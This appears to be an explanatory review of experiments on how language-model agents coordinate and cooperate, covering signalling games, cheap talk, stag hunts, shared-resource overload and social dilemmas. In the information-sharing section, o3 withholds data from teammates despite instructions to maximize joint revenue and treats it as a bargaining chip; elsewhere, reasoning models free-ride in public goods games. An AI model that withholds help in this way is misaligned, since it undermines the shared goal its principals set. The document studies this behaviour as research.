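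The table shows average scores when players picked an option they liked and when they tried to match a partner. The Llama and Qwen figures each combine several large models from one family.

| Questions and task | People | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam, free choice | 1.12 | 2.02 | 1.77 |
| Amsterdam, trying to match | 1.85 | 2.24 | 1.92 |
| Nottingham, free choice | 1.20 | 2.21 | 1.99 |
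| Nottingham, trying to match | 2.18 | 2.50 | 2.14 |

The models did about as well as people or better when they tried to match. People's choices were scattered until they had a reason to match, which raised their scores by 0.7 to 1.0. The models' scores rose by only 0.15 to 0.3. They matched mostly because models from the same family tend to choose the same thing even without a reason to match.

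Habits like these help less when the partner has different ones. When Aharon and colleagues pooled the answers of Llama, Qwen and OpenAI's GPT-oss models, people clearly outscored them on the Nottingham questions. One question asked players to choose between winning champagne, chocolate, money, a trophy or nothing. People who were trying to match overwhelmingly chose money and scored 4.33. The models most often chose chocolate and scored 2.71, slightly less than the 2.8 they scored when they weren't trying to match.

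### More effort without better matching

GPT-oss lets users set reasoning effort to low, medium or high, so Aharon and colleagues could vary effort without changing the model. More effort did not clearly improve scores on either set of questions, and sometimes lowered them. The larger model, GPT-oss-120B, often wrote increasingly elaborate arguments and then chose the first option on the list. The researchers had shuffled the lists, so choosing the first option helps two players coordinate only if they see the same order.

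Aharon and colleagues call some of the models' answers overthinking. One question offered the years 1978, 1979, 1980, 1981 and 2000. People guessing a partner's choice mostly chose 2000. Many models chose 1979 because it is the only prime number. At high effort, GPT-oss-120B often chose 1978, the year Nottingham Forest won the English football league. When asked to choose a colour, it often chose red because that is the club's colour.

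The football answers are weaker evidence of overthinking than they seem, because they came from a version of the prompt that told the model that it and its partner were from Nottingham and that it should choose accordingly. A model that thought of the local football club was following instructions. Two players who both choose 1978 also score as much as two who both choose 2000, so 1978 is not a wrong answer in itself. Long reasoning causes trouble in these games because it keeps producing new reasons to choose one answer or another, and the partner may stop at a different reason.

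Model size and reasoning effort had different effects in the bargaining game that Aharon and colleagues also tested. Two players see the same discs scattered over a board, and each assigns every disc to one player or the other. If they agree on a disc, the player assigned it gets its value. If they disagree, both lose a fifth of its value. Each disc is in effect a battle-of-the-sexes game.

The researchers paired two sizes of GPT-oss with choices that university students had made in an earlier experiment. The smaller model and its human partner averaged 47 points together, and the larger model and its partner averaged 61. Almost all of the extra points went to the human, because the larger model made fewer claims that clashed with the human's. Greater capability helped here, but longer reasoning didn't. Averaged over both models, the joint total was 53 points at low reasoning effort, 55 at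 medium and 54 at high.

### The Cat and Dog game

GPT-oss is well behind the best current models. In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) tested several newer models in nine small games. *Zero-shot coordination* means that agents from different developers have to work together the first time they meet, with no chance to agree on a plan. The games are all fully cooperative, meaning that both players get the same score, so neither can gain by letting the other down.

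In the Cat and Dog game, a wall separates two players, Alice and Bob. Alice sees either a cat or a dog on her side, and Bob has to guess which it is. Alice can end the game for 1 point, give up 5 points to remove the wall so that Bob sees the animal, turn on a light on Bob's side, or leave the light off. Bob then names an animal or passes. A correct guess earns 10 points, a wrong one loses 10, and passing earns half a point.

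Alice can use the light without a penalty, and it could give Bob all the information he needs. The pair always gets 10 points if both take "on" to mean cat and "off" to mean dog, or if both use the opposite code. The rules don't favour either code, but if Alice uses one and Bob uses the other, they always lose 10 points.

| Alice's choice | Bob uses the same code | Bob uses the opposite code | Bob passes |
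|---|---|---|---|
| Signal with the light | 10 | −10 | 0.5 |
| Remove the wall | 5 | 5 | −4.5 |
| End the game | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Once the wall is down, Bob can see the animal and has no reason to pass, so removing the wall guarantees 5 points. If Bob acts on the light, and $q$ is the chance that he uses Alice's code, then the light earns $10q - 10(1-q) = 20q - 10$ points on average. That is more than 5 only if $q$ is above three quarters. If Bob is equally likely to use either code, the average is zero. Alice needs only one step of reasoning about Bob to find the safe choice, as long as she doesn't convince herself that he shares her code.

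### How models invent a convention

Many of the strongest models did persuade themselves to try for the 10 points. In one game, Gemini 3 Pro played Alice and GPT-5.2 played Bob. Gemini noted in its written reasoning that neither code was better than the other and that removing the wall would guarantee 5 points. It tried for the 10 points anyway, arguing that an action usually goes with the first option, so "on" would mean cat. GPT-5.2 saw that the light was on, reasoned that "the natural convention" was for "on" to mean dog, and never considered passing.

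Hayler and colleagues found that models were very reluctant to give up 5 points to remove the wall. To avoid losing the points, a model needs a reason to trust the light, and it can easily find one. The same thing happened when models wrote programs to play the game. Some programs put cat before dog and "on" before "off", so "on" meant cat. Others treated "off" and "on" as 0 and 1, so "off" meant cat. An alphabetical rule would also give different answers in different languages, since the German *Hund* (dog) comes before *Katze* (cat).

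Some models didn't use their own code properly. When Hayler and colleagues gave each model the same situation 100 times, Grok 4.1 Fast and Qwen3-Max-Thinking turned the light on no matter which animal they saw, so Bob couldn't tell from the light which animal it was.

Two much smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, did better. They nearly always removed the wall as Alice and passed as Bob when they saw only the light. Qwen3-14B has 14 billion parameters, while Qwen3-Max-Thinking, from the same developer, has about a trillion.

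It is less clear why the smaller models played safe. Their choices got much worse when the researchers switched their reasoning off, so they weren't playing safe for lack of reasoning. They may have been less inventive in finding arguments for a code, and so stopped at the guaranteed 5 points. But their caution depended on how the game was presented. When Hayler and colleagues replaced "on" and "off" with red and blue lights, both models removed the wall less often, although the payoffs were the same. Qwen3-14B was more likely to end the game for 1 point instead, and still more so when the instructions were in German. These changes would not have affected a model that fully understood why the wall should come down.

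Hayler and colleagues also told the models that their partner was an identical copy. This makes signalling more attractive, because a model that consistently finds one code "natural" could rely on its copy to use the same one. GPT-5.2 then removed the wall only about 5% of the time, down from about 75%, and turned the light on for both animals. In the smaller models, the rate of removing the wall fell from over 95% to around 50% when the animal was a dog. The models behaved as if they shared a code with their copies, but most of them did not use a code consistently. Gemini 3 Pro was an exception and used "on" for cat reliably enough to coordinate with itself.

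### When more effort makes models more cautious

Hayler and colleagues varied reasoning effort in five models. They reported average scores for two smaller models and, for three of the strongest, how often the model removed the wall when it played Alice.

| Model | Measure | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | Average score | 3.23 | 0.97 | 0.86 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | Average score | 1.20 | −0.75 | 0.41 |
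| GPT-5.6 Sol | Removes the wall | 6% | 6% | 11% |
| Grok 4.5 | Removes the wall | 26% | 46% | 49% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Removes the wall | 0% | 13% | 74% |

With more reasoning effort, GPT-5 mini was more likely to assume that its partner shared its code, and its score fell. Hayler and colleagues describe the same tendency in Grok 4.1 Fast, but Grok's scores vary so much between games that the differences in the table could easily be chance.

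Claude Opus 5 changed the most, and in the opposite direction. It always used the light at low effort, but removed the wall about three times out of four at high effort. If the light scores zero on average, as it does with a partner equally likely to use either code, this change raises the expected score from 0 to 3.7 points. A plausible explanation is that a model first comes up with a code, and only longer and better reasoning leads it to consider whether its partner would come up with the same one. GPT-5 mini instead used its extra effort to justify the code.

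General capability didn't guarantee caution either. GPT-5.6 Sol is a more capable successor to GPT-5.2, but it removed the wall far less often, even at high effort. Gemini, by contrast, seems to have become more cautious. In a later set of 20 games with four different partners, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored exactly 5 points every time it played Alice, which is possible only if it always removed the wall.

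Removing the wall is the cautious choice, but it isn't always the best one. If nearly all of a model's future partners used the same code, the light would be the better choice, and a model that always removed the wall would give up 5 points a game. The rates in the table show which models accepted that no shared code existed. Those models were right in this experiment, because the strongest models disagreed about what the light meant.

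### Agreeing on principles in advance

Hayler and colleagues propose that developers agree on a short set of general principles, called a *coordination-friendly definition*, and put it in every agent's instructions. The version they wrote by hand doesn't mention cats, dogs or lights. It tells an agent to avoid any plan that depends on an arbitrary convention. The agent checks for this by asking whether it could swap its signals for equivalent ones, or swap the roles of two players in the same position.

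With these principles in their instructions, Grok 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.2 scored 5 points in every game, in every pairing. Showing them examples of good play from three other games worked much less well. The principles also reversed the effect of reasoning effort on GPT-5 mini. Its average score rose from 4.47 at low effort to 4.92 at high effort with them, but fell from 3.23 to 0.86 without them.

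The principles can make agents too cautious. In a ten-round version of the game, two players can try out a signal, see whether it works and then keep using it. Without the principles, Grok 4.1 Fast playing with a copy of itself averaged 96 out of 100 points, and GPT-5.2 averaged 83. With them, both models played safe in every round and averaged exactly 50. In another game, two players have to cross a fragile bridge one at a time, and with the principles, both sometimes waited for the other to go first. Hayler and colleagues also had a language model search automatically for better wording. The result was shorter and worked better for Grok 4.1 Fast. Its instruction is to prefer actions that make sense under several interpretations a partner might have.

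Shared principles don't fully solve the original problem, because the developers have to coordinate on them first. But they can do that once, publicly and long before any particular game, which is much easier than for two agents to guess each other's codes during the game.

### When players need to choose differently

In the games so far, players mostly succeed by thinking alike, but when two drivers meet on a road with room for only one car, they need to do different things. Hayler and colleagues mention two self-driving Waymo cars that met at a narrow passage and got stuck because both tried to give way. Two copies of the same driver with the same view of the road will tend to repeat the mistake because they reason in the same way.

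In *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, Mori and Johnson (2026) studied a larger version of this problem. In each round, every agent decided whether to request one unit of a limited resource, such as electricity or bandwidth. In their main comparison, four agents shared a resource that could serve two. An agent gained a point if it requested a unit and at most two agents did so, or if it held back and more than two requested one. Otherwise it lost a point. The agents saw how many had made requests in recent rounds, but could not communicate.

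Groups of larger models, such as GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, overloaded the resource in 72.5% of rounds, compared with 53.8% for groups of smaller models. If all four agents had decided by coin toss, the rate would have been 31.25%. Mori and Johnson attribute this to the agents reasoning alike. If every agent reasons that the last round was quiet and so this is a good time to make a request, they all make one together. The better they are at spotting the pattern, the more similarly they act.

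That can happen, but the payoffs alone explain much of the overload. If the other three agents toss coins, an agent that makes a request wins half the time, while an agent that holds back wins only one time in eight. Self-interested agents would therefore make requests more than half the time. Neither choice does better when each agent makes a request about 65% of the time, and overloads then occur in 57% of rounds. The smaller models were close to that. To do as well as they would by tossing coins, the agents would need restraint, which is cooperation in the narrow sense, as well as coordination.

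The larger models did worse than this, but not necessarily because their choices were correlated. Four agents that each independently made requests 74% of the time would produce the same overload rate. In related three-player games with the larger models, the agents' choices were almost uncorrelated from round to round. Overload also depended heavily on the personality described in the prompt. Groups of agents described as cautious overloaded the resource in 25% of rounds, and groups described as optimists did so in 89%. Mori and Johnson acknowledge that personalities and other settings differed between the large and small models. Their experiment also varied model size, not reasoning effort, so it is weak evidence that better reasoning causes overload.

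In a follow-up, *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (Johnson, 2026) found that the effect depends on how scarce the resource is. When the resource could serve fewer than about half of the agents, groups of seven that combined different models with a simple learning rule caused more overloads than independent random choice. When it could serve clearly more than half, they caused almost none. But the models were tiny, from the GPT-2 generation, and only predicted the next number in a sequence. Johnson uses "sophistication" to mean variety and learning, and none of these agents reasoned about the others.

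Experiments with newer models show more directly how similar reasoning can hinder coordination. *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents* (2026) tested groups of four agents running on GPT-6 Sol or Gemini 3.8 Flash. Each agent had to decide whether to take part in something, and the benchmark was a group whose agents each took part independently with a probability of one third. A language model has no die to roll, so the agents used whatever information they had, such as the long number that identifies each agent. They read its first digits as a fraction and took part if the fraction was below a threshold.

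This is a clever solution for one agent, but it works for a group only if the identifiers are unrelated. If four agents each decide independently to take part with a probability of one third, they all make the same decision about 21% of the time. If their identifiers begin with the same digits and they all use the same rule, they make the same decision every time. The agents' reasoning is the same in both cases, and only the identifiers change. Giving each agent its own random number is an easy remedy, and in a separate auditing task the models did follow such a number when they had one.

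### When reasoning leads both players to the same place

Reasoning helps agents who can't communicate if it leads each of them to a plan that fits the others'. The clearest case is a game with one best plan that players can find by thinking about each other. In one of Hayler and colleagues' games, Bob has a lever that releases either a trampoline or a tiger. Only Alice can see which, and she can't tell him. She can jump, and Bob sees whether she does before he decides whether to pull. No sensible Alice would jump if a tiger might come out, so if she jumps, Bob can infer that it is safe to pull. Several language models worked this out. Standard learning algorithms, which improve by trial and error, mostly settle on never jumping and never pulling the lever, because neither player gains by changing alone.

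But having a single best plan isn't always enough. Hayler and colleagues had models write programs for two versions of a small card game in which the first player can use move A or C to signal whether they hold card 1 or card 2. A third move, B, gives both players a safe 8 points. In one version, both possible codes (A for card 1 and C for card 2, or the reverse) are worth 10 points. As in Cat and Dog, the programs couldn't choose between them by payoff, but nearly all used the first code because it follows the order of the letters and numbers. Programs written by different models averaged 9.5 points when they played together.

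In the other version, only the reverse code is sure to earn 10 points. The programs averaged only 6.5 points, less than they would have got by playing safe, because some followed the payoffs and others followed the order of the labels. Yet this version should be easier by pure reasoning about payoffs, since it has a unique best plan. The same conflict appeared in a game where one lever had a slightly higher payoff and another had a big red arrow pointing at it. Gemini 3 Pro reliably chose the lever with the higher payoff, while Claude Opus 4.5 chose the one with the arrow all six times. Either rule would have worked if both models had followed it. People had the same trouble in the X and Y experiment.

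Better reasoning can help a player find the best plan, but it can also show that no plan is safe to rely on, as seems to have happened with Claude Opus 5 in Cat and Dog. When two sensible rules lead to different choices, a player can understand both perfectly and still not know which one its partner will follow.

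## Do stronger models coordinate better when they can communicate?

Alice could solve Cat and Dog by telling Bob before the game that "on" means cat. He has no reason to doubt her, because she would lose as many points as he would if she misled him. Once he believes her, using that code is also her best choice. Game theorists call a message *cheap talk* if the sender loses nothing by sending it and it binds nobody. Cheap talk should be nearly enough for players who want the same outcome, since none of them gains by lying.

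Players still have to settle on one proposal. In pure matching, two players who simultaneously announce a side at random name the same side half the time. If they announce again whenever they differ, the chance that they still disagree after five tries is 1 in 32. They also have to listen to each other. If Bob ignores Alice's messages, she has no reason to make them meaningful, and if they are meaningless, he has no reason to listen. This is called a babbling equilibrium, and every game with cheap talk has one. Language models should escape it easily, because they already agree on what words like "left" mean.

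In the stag hunt with payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 0, promises are harder to believe because even a player who plans to hunt hare gains by promising stag (Aumann's objection). *Peace Talk and Conflict Traps* (2025) proves a similar result for a model in which every kind of sender wants the receiver to cooperate. If one message made cooperation more likely than another, every sender would choose it, and the receiver would learn nothing from it. The proof covers any finite number of free messages.

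Aumann's objection depends on a hare being worth more when the partner hunts stag. If a hare is worth the same whatever the partner does, a hare hunter gains nothing from falsely promising to hunt stag, and even a slight preference for honesty makes promises credible.

### One-word messages in the stag hunt

*Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (Madmoun and Lahlou, 2025) used payoffs of this second kind. Four players each get 10 points if all of them hunt stag. If anyone hunts hare, the stag hunters get 0 and the hare hunters get 3. Stag is the better choice only if the chance that all three others hunt it is above 30%. If they choose independently and are equally likely to hunt stag, each must do so with a probability above about 67%. If the other three toss coins, the chance that they all hunt stag is 12.5%, so hare is the safer choice. In half of the settings, each player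 first broadcast a single word to the group.

| Group | Hunting stag without messages | Hunting stag with one word |
|---|---|---|
| Four different models | 0% | 96.7% |
| Two pairs of models from the same family | 52.2% | 100% |

The models were versions of Mixtral, Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek. They soon settled on the word "stag", which made up 73% of messages in successful rounds. Words like "together" worked less well, because they didn't name an action. Although each model wrote out some reasoning before choosing, none was a reasoning model, so using messages to coordinate in this way doesn't take an especially strong model. But the payoffs gave the models no motive to lie, and dealing with that motive is the harder part of the problem.

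Two other experiments kept that motive. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (Lorè, Zhu and Heydari, 2026) had pairs of small models play ten rounds of a stag hunt in which a hare hunter gets 3 points if the partner hunts stag and 1 if not. When each player could send a sentence before choosing, the share of rounds in which both hunted stag rose from 55.9% to 82.5%. Almost all of the gain came from two of the four models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Granite 3.3 8B, so it is weaker evidence against Aumann than it looks. Without messages, those two tended to switch actions after every round, whatever the game, and with messages they mostly stopped. The other two models hunted stag 87% and 91% of the time without messages, and 86% and 92% with them. Mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma also rose, from 42.2% to 72.3%, so the benefit of messages was not specific to coordination.

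Communication can also make agents choose stag less often. In *When Numbers Start Talking*, Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2026) used payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 0 and told each agent to be either cooperative or selfish, without revealing its partner's instructions. When one agent of each kind played a single round, Mistral Large chose stag about 50% of the time without messages and 27% after a conversation in English. DeepSeek-V3 chose it 37% of the time after a conversation and more than 81% of the time otherwise. One plausible reason is that the cooperative agent learned from the conversation that its partner would probably hunt hare.

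### How a group loses trust

In *Byzantine Cheap Talk*, El Mir, Takáč and Lahlou (2026) reused the four-player game, this time with five rounds. With one-word messages, all four players hunted stag in 77% of rounds. They then replaced one player with a program that always broadcast "stag" and always hunted hare. The share of the other players who hunted stag fell from 98% in the first round to 43% in the second. Switching to hare was the right choice, because a group with such a member can never catch the stag. Mixtral and DeepSeek usually switched permanently and averaged 2.42 points a round. Qwen and Llama mostly kept hunting stag and averaged 0.45.

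GPT-4o sometimes hunted hare before anyone had broken a promise. In one line-up, it did so in the first round of 8 out of 13 games. As in the Cat and Dog game, a model that looks for reasons can find one for almost any choice. In one of those 8 games, all the players had broadcast some form of "stag", but GPT-4o reasoned that the differences in capitalization might signal uncertainty, so hare was safer.

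Uncertainty about missing messages hurt coordination even more. El Mir and colleagues limited which messages each player could see and told only some groups about the limits. In the ring, players saw only their two neighbours' words, and in the star, everyone but a central player saw only that player's word.

| Who sees which words | All hunt stag, players told of the limits | All hunt stag, players not told |
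|---|---|---|
| Everyone sees all | 70% | 100% |
| Ring | 5% | 100% |
| Star | 0% | 80% |

El Mir and colleagues conclude that agents stop trusting the group when they start to reason about messages they can't see. That probably explains part of the difference, but the instructions also differed in other ways. The researchers prompted players who knew about the limits to consider what unseen players might have said and whether it was safe to cooperate. For the others, they removed the number of players from the instructions, so a player in the ring who saw two promises could easily think everyone had promised. Even when everyone saw every message, the two versions of the instructions gave 70% and 100%, so wording alone had a large effect.

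In a social dilemma, talk is even less reliable. Madmoun and Lahlou's models also played a public goods game in which they could pay to punish one another. Contributors got back 0.4 tokens for each token they contributed. One-word messages raised contributions from 48% to 71% but lowered the average payoff from 184 tokens to 128. Higher contributions increase the group's total, so the loss must have come from punishment. When the return was raised to a full token, contributors lost nothing by contributing, and models that could exchange messages contributed everything they had.

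### Coordinating over thousands of steps

In these games, an agent says one word and chooses between two actions. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (Tessera, Szecsenyi and colleagues, 2026) tested something closer to real teamwork. In its benchmark, ALEM, three agents spend up to 10,000 steps in a survival world, where they explore, gather materials, make tools, build and fight. Some tasks require two or three agents to act on the same target in the same step. In others, one agent starts a job and another has to finish it within a short time. Some joint tasks are small stag hunts, with a safe reward for acting alone and a larger one for acting together. The agents can message the whole team at every step and keep private notes.

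Tessera and colleagues gave each team separate scores for basic progress and coordination, as percentages of the maximum. They tested 13 models, each in a team with two copies of itself. On the hardest setting, the average coordination score was 6.9%. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest of the models, at 17.5%. Three of the researchers, playing as a team, scored 18.9% in a single session of only 455 steps.

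GPT-5.4 was the exception, coming second in basic progress with 11.8% but scoring only 4.2% for coordination, less than half the score of the much smaller Gemma 4 26B. Tessera and colleagues take this as evidence that skill at individual tasks does not guarantee coordination. That is correct, but the two scores still tend to rise together, with a correlation of about 0.7 across all 13 models in this setting, including GPT-5.4.

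Tessera and colleagues removed messages, private notes and reasoning one at a time to find out what the agents relied on. They could switch reasoning off in Gemma 4 31B, but could only set it to its lowest level in Gemini.

| Hardest setting | Gemini: coordination | Gemini: basic progress | Gemma: coordination | Gemma: basic progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything available | 17.5% | 13.8% | 8.8% | 7.3% |
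| No messages | 5.3% | 11.6% | 3.8% | 8.3% |
| No private notes | 13.1% | 13.6% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Little or no reasoning | 9.7% | 10.3% | 5.5% | 4.6% |

Removing messages reduced coordination the most, by 70% for Gemini and 57% for Gemma, but had little effect on basic progress. Reducing reasoning lowered both coordination and basic progress by 37% in Gemma, so reasoning helped coordination no more than it helped basic progress. In Gemini, coordination fell by 45% and basic progress by 25%. This is consistent with reasoning being especially useful for coordination, but the result comes from one model, with ten games per condition.

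The effects of reasoning and communication were also hard to separate, because Gemini wrote worse messages when it reasoned less. Their average length fell from 132 characters to 53, and the share containing an instruction to act fell from 74% to 39%. With full reasoning, Gemini gave a time for a joint action in 36% of its messages and Gemma in 22%. Timing matters when three agents have to strike the same tree in the same step. A stronger model may therefore coordinate better partly because it sends more useful messages.

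Tessera and colleagues tried six teams that mixed different models. Although the models shared a common language, every team scored lower for coordination than the same models did on average when teamed with their own copies. The mean difference was 3.3 percentage points. Basic progress rose slightly in most of the mixed teams.

### Free help that models withhold

*More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) tests whether communication and a shared goal are enough for strong models to work well together when they lose nothing by helping. Ten agents, all copies of one model, work for an imaginary company for 20 rounds. Each agent starts with its own share of 100 pieces of information and always has two tasks, each requiring four particular pieces. A public directory shows who holds what. Agents can send as many requests and pieces as they like without penalty, and they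 keep a copy of everything they send. Each finished task earns $10,000 for the agent that submits it, but the instructions tell every agent to cooperate and maximize the system's total revenue.

The best policy is to request every missing piece, send whatever others request, and submit each task once it is complete. A task then takes two rounds, so ten agents with two tasks each can finish about 200 tasks in 20 rounds. A simple program that followed this policy averaged 204. OpenAI's o3 finished 34, or 17% of the program's average, while the weaker o3-mini finished 103, or 50%.

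Yadav and colleagues measured capability by ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. Across eight models, all from 2025, the correlation between these ratings and performance in the game was only 0.16. With so few models, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.6 to 0.8. The result shows that a stronger model can do much worse than a weaker one, but it doesn't rule out that stronger models usually do better.

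A low score could mean that a model can't play the game or that it won't share. To tell these explanations apart, Yadav and colleagues automated one side of the exchange at a time. In one version, the system sent every useful request, and the models only had to answer requests and submit tasks. In the other, the system answered every request truthfully, and the models only had to make requests and submit tasks.

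| Share of the optimum | Normal game | Requests automated | Answers automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 91% | 80% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46% | 71% | 76% |
| GPT-5-mini | 39% | 19% | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31% | 86% | 26% |
| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6% | 30% | 14% |

o3 reached 95% when requests for information were answered automatically, but only 15% when it had to answer them itself. It could request information and finish tasks, so its problem was sharing information. Gemini 2.5 Flash shared readily but was bad at asking.

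Withholding even a little information does a lot of harm in this game. In the normal version, o3 answered about 60% of requests. If an agent is missing four pieces and each independently has a 60% chance of arriving, all four arrive together only 13% of the time. Otherwise, the agent has to ask again.

The test is less clear for o3-mini. Automatic requests should have made its work easier, but its score fell from 50% to 17%. It still answered 77% of the requests, but it submitted only 61% of the tasks it could have, down from 95%. Getting so many requests in every round may have distracted it. That explanation fits its private notes, where Yadav and colleagues found signs of deliberate withholding in only 0.1% of the thoughts it wrote down before acting.

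The figure was 39% for o3, 8% for GPT-5-mini, and zero for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. In one note, o3 called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip". The 39% may be too high, because the search counted every use of the word "leverage", even in harmless phrases such as "leverage the directory". Yadav and colleagues also acknowledge that written thoughts may justify a choice rather than cause it. But withholding is still the best explanation of o3's low score, because o3 wrote about bargaining, withheld information, and did well as soon as the system shared information on its behalf.

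Yadav and colleagues then tried three remedies. Paying the sender $1,000 for each piece shared, a tenth of a task's value, raised o3 from 17% of the optimum to 49%. Spelling out the best policy in three steps raised it to 31%. Hiding the other agents' earnings, public system messages and the agent's own earlier thoughts raised it only to 21%, and lowered Claude Sonnet 4 from 65% to 55%. GPT-5-mini rose from 39% to 77% with the three steps and to 67% with the bonus. One of the steps was to send information to anyone who had asked for it, so some of the withholding stopped when the instructions specified the action as well as the goal.

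### Bargaining over nothing

Ordinary selfishness doesn't explain what o3 did. Sending information doesn't change the sender's own revenue, so a selfish agent has no direct reason to share or withhold it. Sharing also isn't cooperation in the narrow sense, because it requires no sacrifice. Agents that pursue the goal in their instructions all have the same goal, so sharing is clearly the right choice for them.

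Withholding makes sense in a market, where a seller gives up the goods and wants something in return. Senders here lost nothing, but in one note o3 proposed waiting for replies before sending anything "so I can retain what I need". A selfish agent might hold back information to push others into sharing first, which works only if a partner is willing to go first. All ten agents were copies of the same model, so if each waited for the others, none would send anything.

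So o3 may have reasoned competently about the wrong game. Yadav and colleagues don't establish where the market idea came from. Possible sources include training text full of negotiations and training that rewards a model for its own score. Reasoning training can't be the whole explanation, since Gemini 2.5 Pro is also a reasoning model and shared almost everything.

Cheap talk works in a common-interest game because the players know that their interests coincide. An agent that treats its teammates as trading partners loses that advantage, even if its instructions state a shared goal, and can use messages to bargain. More reasoning could correct the mistake if the model used it to check whether sharing would lower its own payoff, but it could also make the model better at bargaining. A bonus for sharing avoids the problem by rewarding the helper, but whoever sets the bonus has to know in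 advance which acts are helpful and be able to count them.

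## Do models that reason more cooperate less in social dilemmas?

The agents running on o3 withheld help that they could have given at no loss to themselves. In a social dilemma, helping means giving up points, and one step of reasoning is enough to see that keeping them earns more in a game played once. Reasoning could therefore reduce cooperation in a model that cooperates by default, but it shouldn't affect one that already defects or that gives weight to the other players' points.

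The best evidence that thinking makes people selfish did not hold up when 21 laboratories repeated the experiment. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025), which borrows the original study's title, tests the same idea on language models. Reasoning is easier to control in a model than in a person under time pressure, because Li and Shirado could ask the model again when it wrote the wrong number of reasoning steps.

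### Thinking before contributing

Their first experiment was a public goods game in which four players each had 100 points and could contribute all or none of them. Contributions were doubled and shared equally, so a contributor lost 50 points and gave each of the other three 50. GPT-4o contributed in 96 of 100 trials when it answered straight away. When it had to write five or six steps of reasoning first, the rate fell by about 60%. The rate stayed low with more steps, and was 33% with 15. In a separate test, asking the model to reflect on its first answer and respond again lowered cooperation by 58%.

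A sharp fall followed by little further change is roughly what theory predicts. But a player can't choose by comparing payoffs unless it has a goal, and the instructions didn't set one. In one trial with five steps, GPT-4o clarified its objective, worked out the results of contributing and of keeping the points, compared the two, and finished by "maximizing self-interest". If it had taken the group's total as its objective, the same calculations would have led it to contribute.

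Keeping the points wasn't clearly the best choice even for a selfish player, because Li and Shirado told the models that future interaction was uncertain. If the other three players contribute until somebody stops, a player who contributes earns 200 points a round, while one who keeps the points earns 250 once and 100 in each later round. Contributing then earns at least as many points on average if the chance of another round is one third or more. GPT-4o may have calculated the payoffs for one round correctly but misjudged what might happen in later rounds.

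### Five families of models

In the second experiment, Li and Shirado compared models with and without built-in reasoning, running 100 trials per model in each game. In their prisoner's dilemma, a player could keep 100 points or give them to the partner, who received double. In the dictator game, the model decided how many of its 100 points to give to a partner who had none. The first number in each cell is for the model without reasoning, and the second is for the model with it.

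| Models | Cooperates in prisoner's dilemma | Contributes to public good | Average gift as dictator |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o / o1 | 95% / 16% | 96% / 20% | 50 / 42 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash / Flash Thinking | 96% / 3% | 100% / 2% | 47 / 30 |
| DeepSeek-V3 / R1 | 3% / 0% | 23% / 0% | 49 / 28 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking off / on | 100% / 96% | 99% / 93% | 41 / 32 |
| Qwen3-30B, thinking off / on | 100% / 0% | 64% / 0% | 50 / 10 |

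The Claude and Qwen rows are the cleanest comparisons because each compares the same model with and without reasoning. Their results are also the two extremes, since Qwen3 went from always cooperating in the prisoner's dilemma to never cooperating, while Claude hardly changed. o1 differs from GPT-4o in more than its reasoning, so part of the gap between them may have other causes. DeepSeek-V3 already defected 97% of the time in the prisoner's dilemma, so its cooperation could hardly fall further.

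All five model families gave less in the dictator game when they reasoned. The game doesn't test cooperation in the narrow sense, since a gift moves points without raising the total. But the model doesn't have to predict what the other player will do, and even a model that answers at once can presumably tell that giving away 50 points leaves it with 50 fewer. Reasoning therefore seems to have changed how much weight the models put on the other player's points, as well as how well they understood the games.

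Li and Shirado also let the models punish other players. In one game, a model that had given points to its partner and received nothing back could give up 6 points to take 30 away from the partner. All five model families punished less often with reasoning, and Qwen3's rate fell from 96% to 57%. When the victim was someone else, the results were mixed. The reasoning model o1 punished in 59% of trials, compared with 98% for GPT-4o, but Claude and DeepSeek punished slightly more often with reasoning. Punishing a stranger one will never meet again is also a sacrifice, so a purely selfish player would never do it.

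### What reasoners earn in a group

In the third experiment, groups of four played ten rounds of the public goods game, with every possible mix of GPT-4o and o1. The players could see what the others had chosen but were not told how many rounds there would be.

Each contribution adds 100 points to the group's total, so a group of four can gain at most 4,000 points over ten rounds, on top of its endowments. Groups of four GPT-4o players earned an average of 3,932 points, while groups of four o1 players earned 740. These figures appear to count only gains beyond the endowments. The o1 players contributed about 20% of the time throughout. Each additional o1 player in a group lowered the group's earnings.

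In mixed groups, o1 tended to earn more than GPT-4o, at least in the early rounds. Players who contribute less always earn more than the others in their group, because everyone gets the same share of the pot and a player who keeps 100 points ends the round 100 points ahead of one who contributes them. In groups with two of each model, 57.5% of players contributed at first, but the rate later settled below 50%. GPT-4o contributed less once it had seen others keep their points, while o1 contributed a little more than it did in groups made up only of o1.

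A lone free rider among three consistent contributors would gain 150 points a round, while each member of a group in which everyone contributes would gain 100. GPT-4o didn't contribute consistently enough for o1 to keep that advantage. The experiment shows that one or two reasoning models can start the breakdown of cooperation typical of social dilemmas in a group that would otherwise do well.

### Rewards, punishments and a surprise in o3-mini

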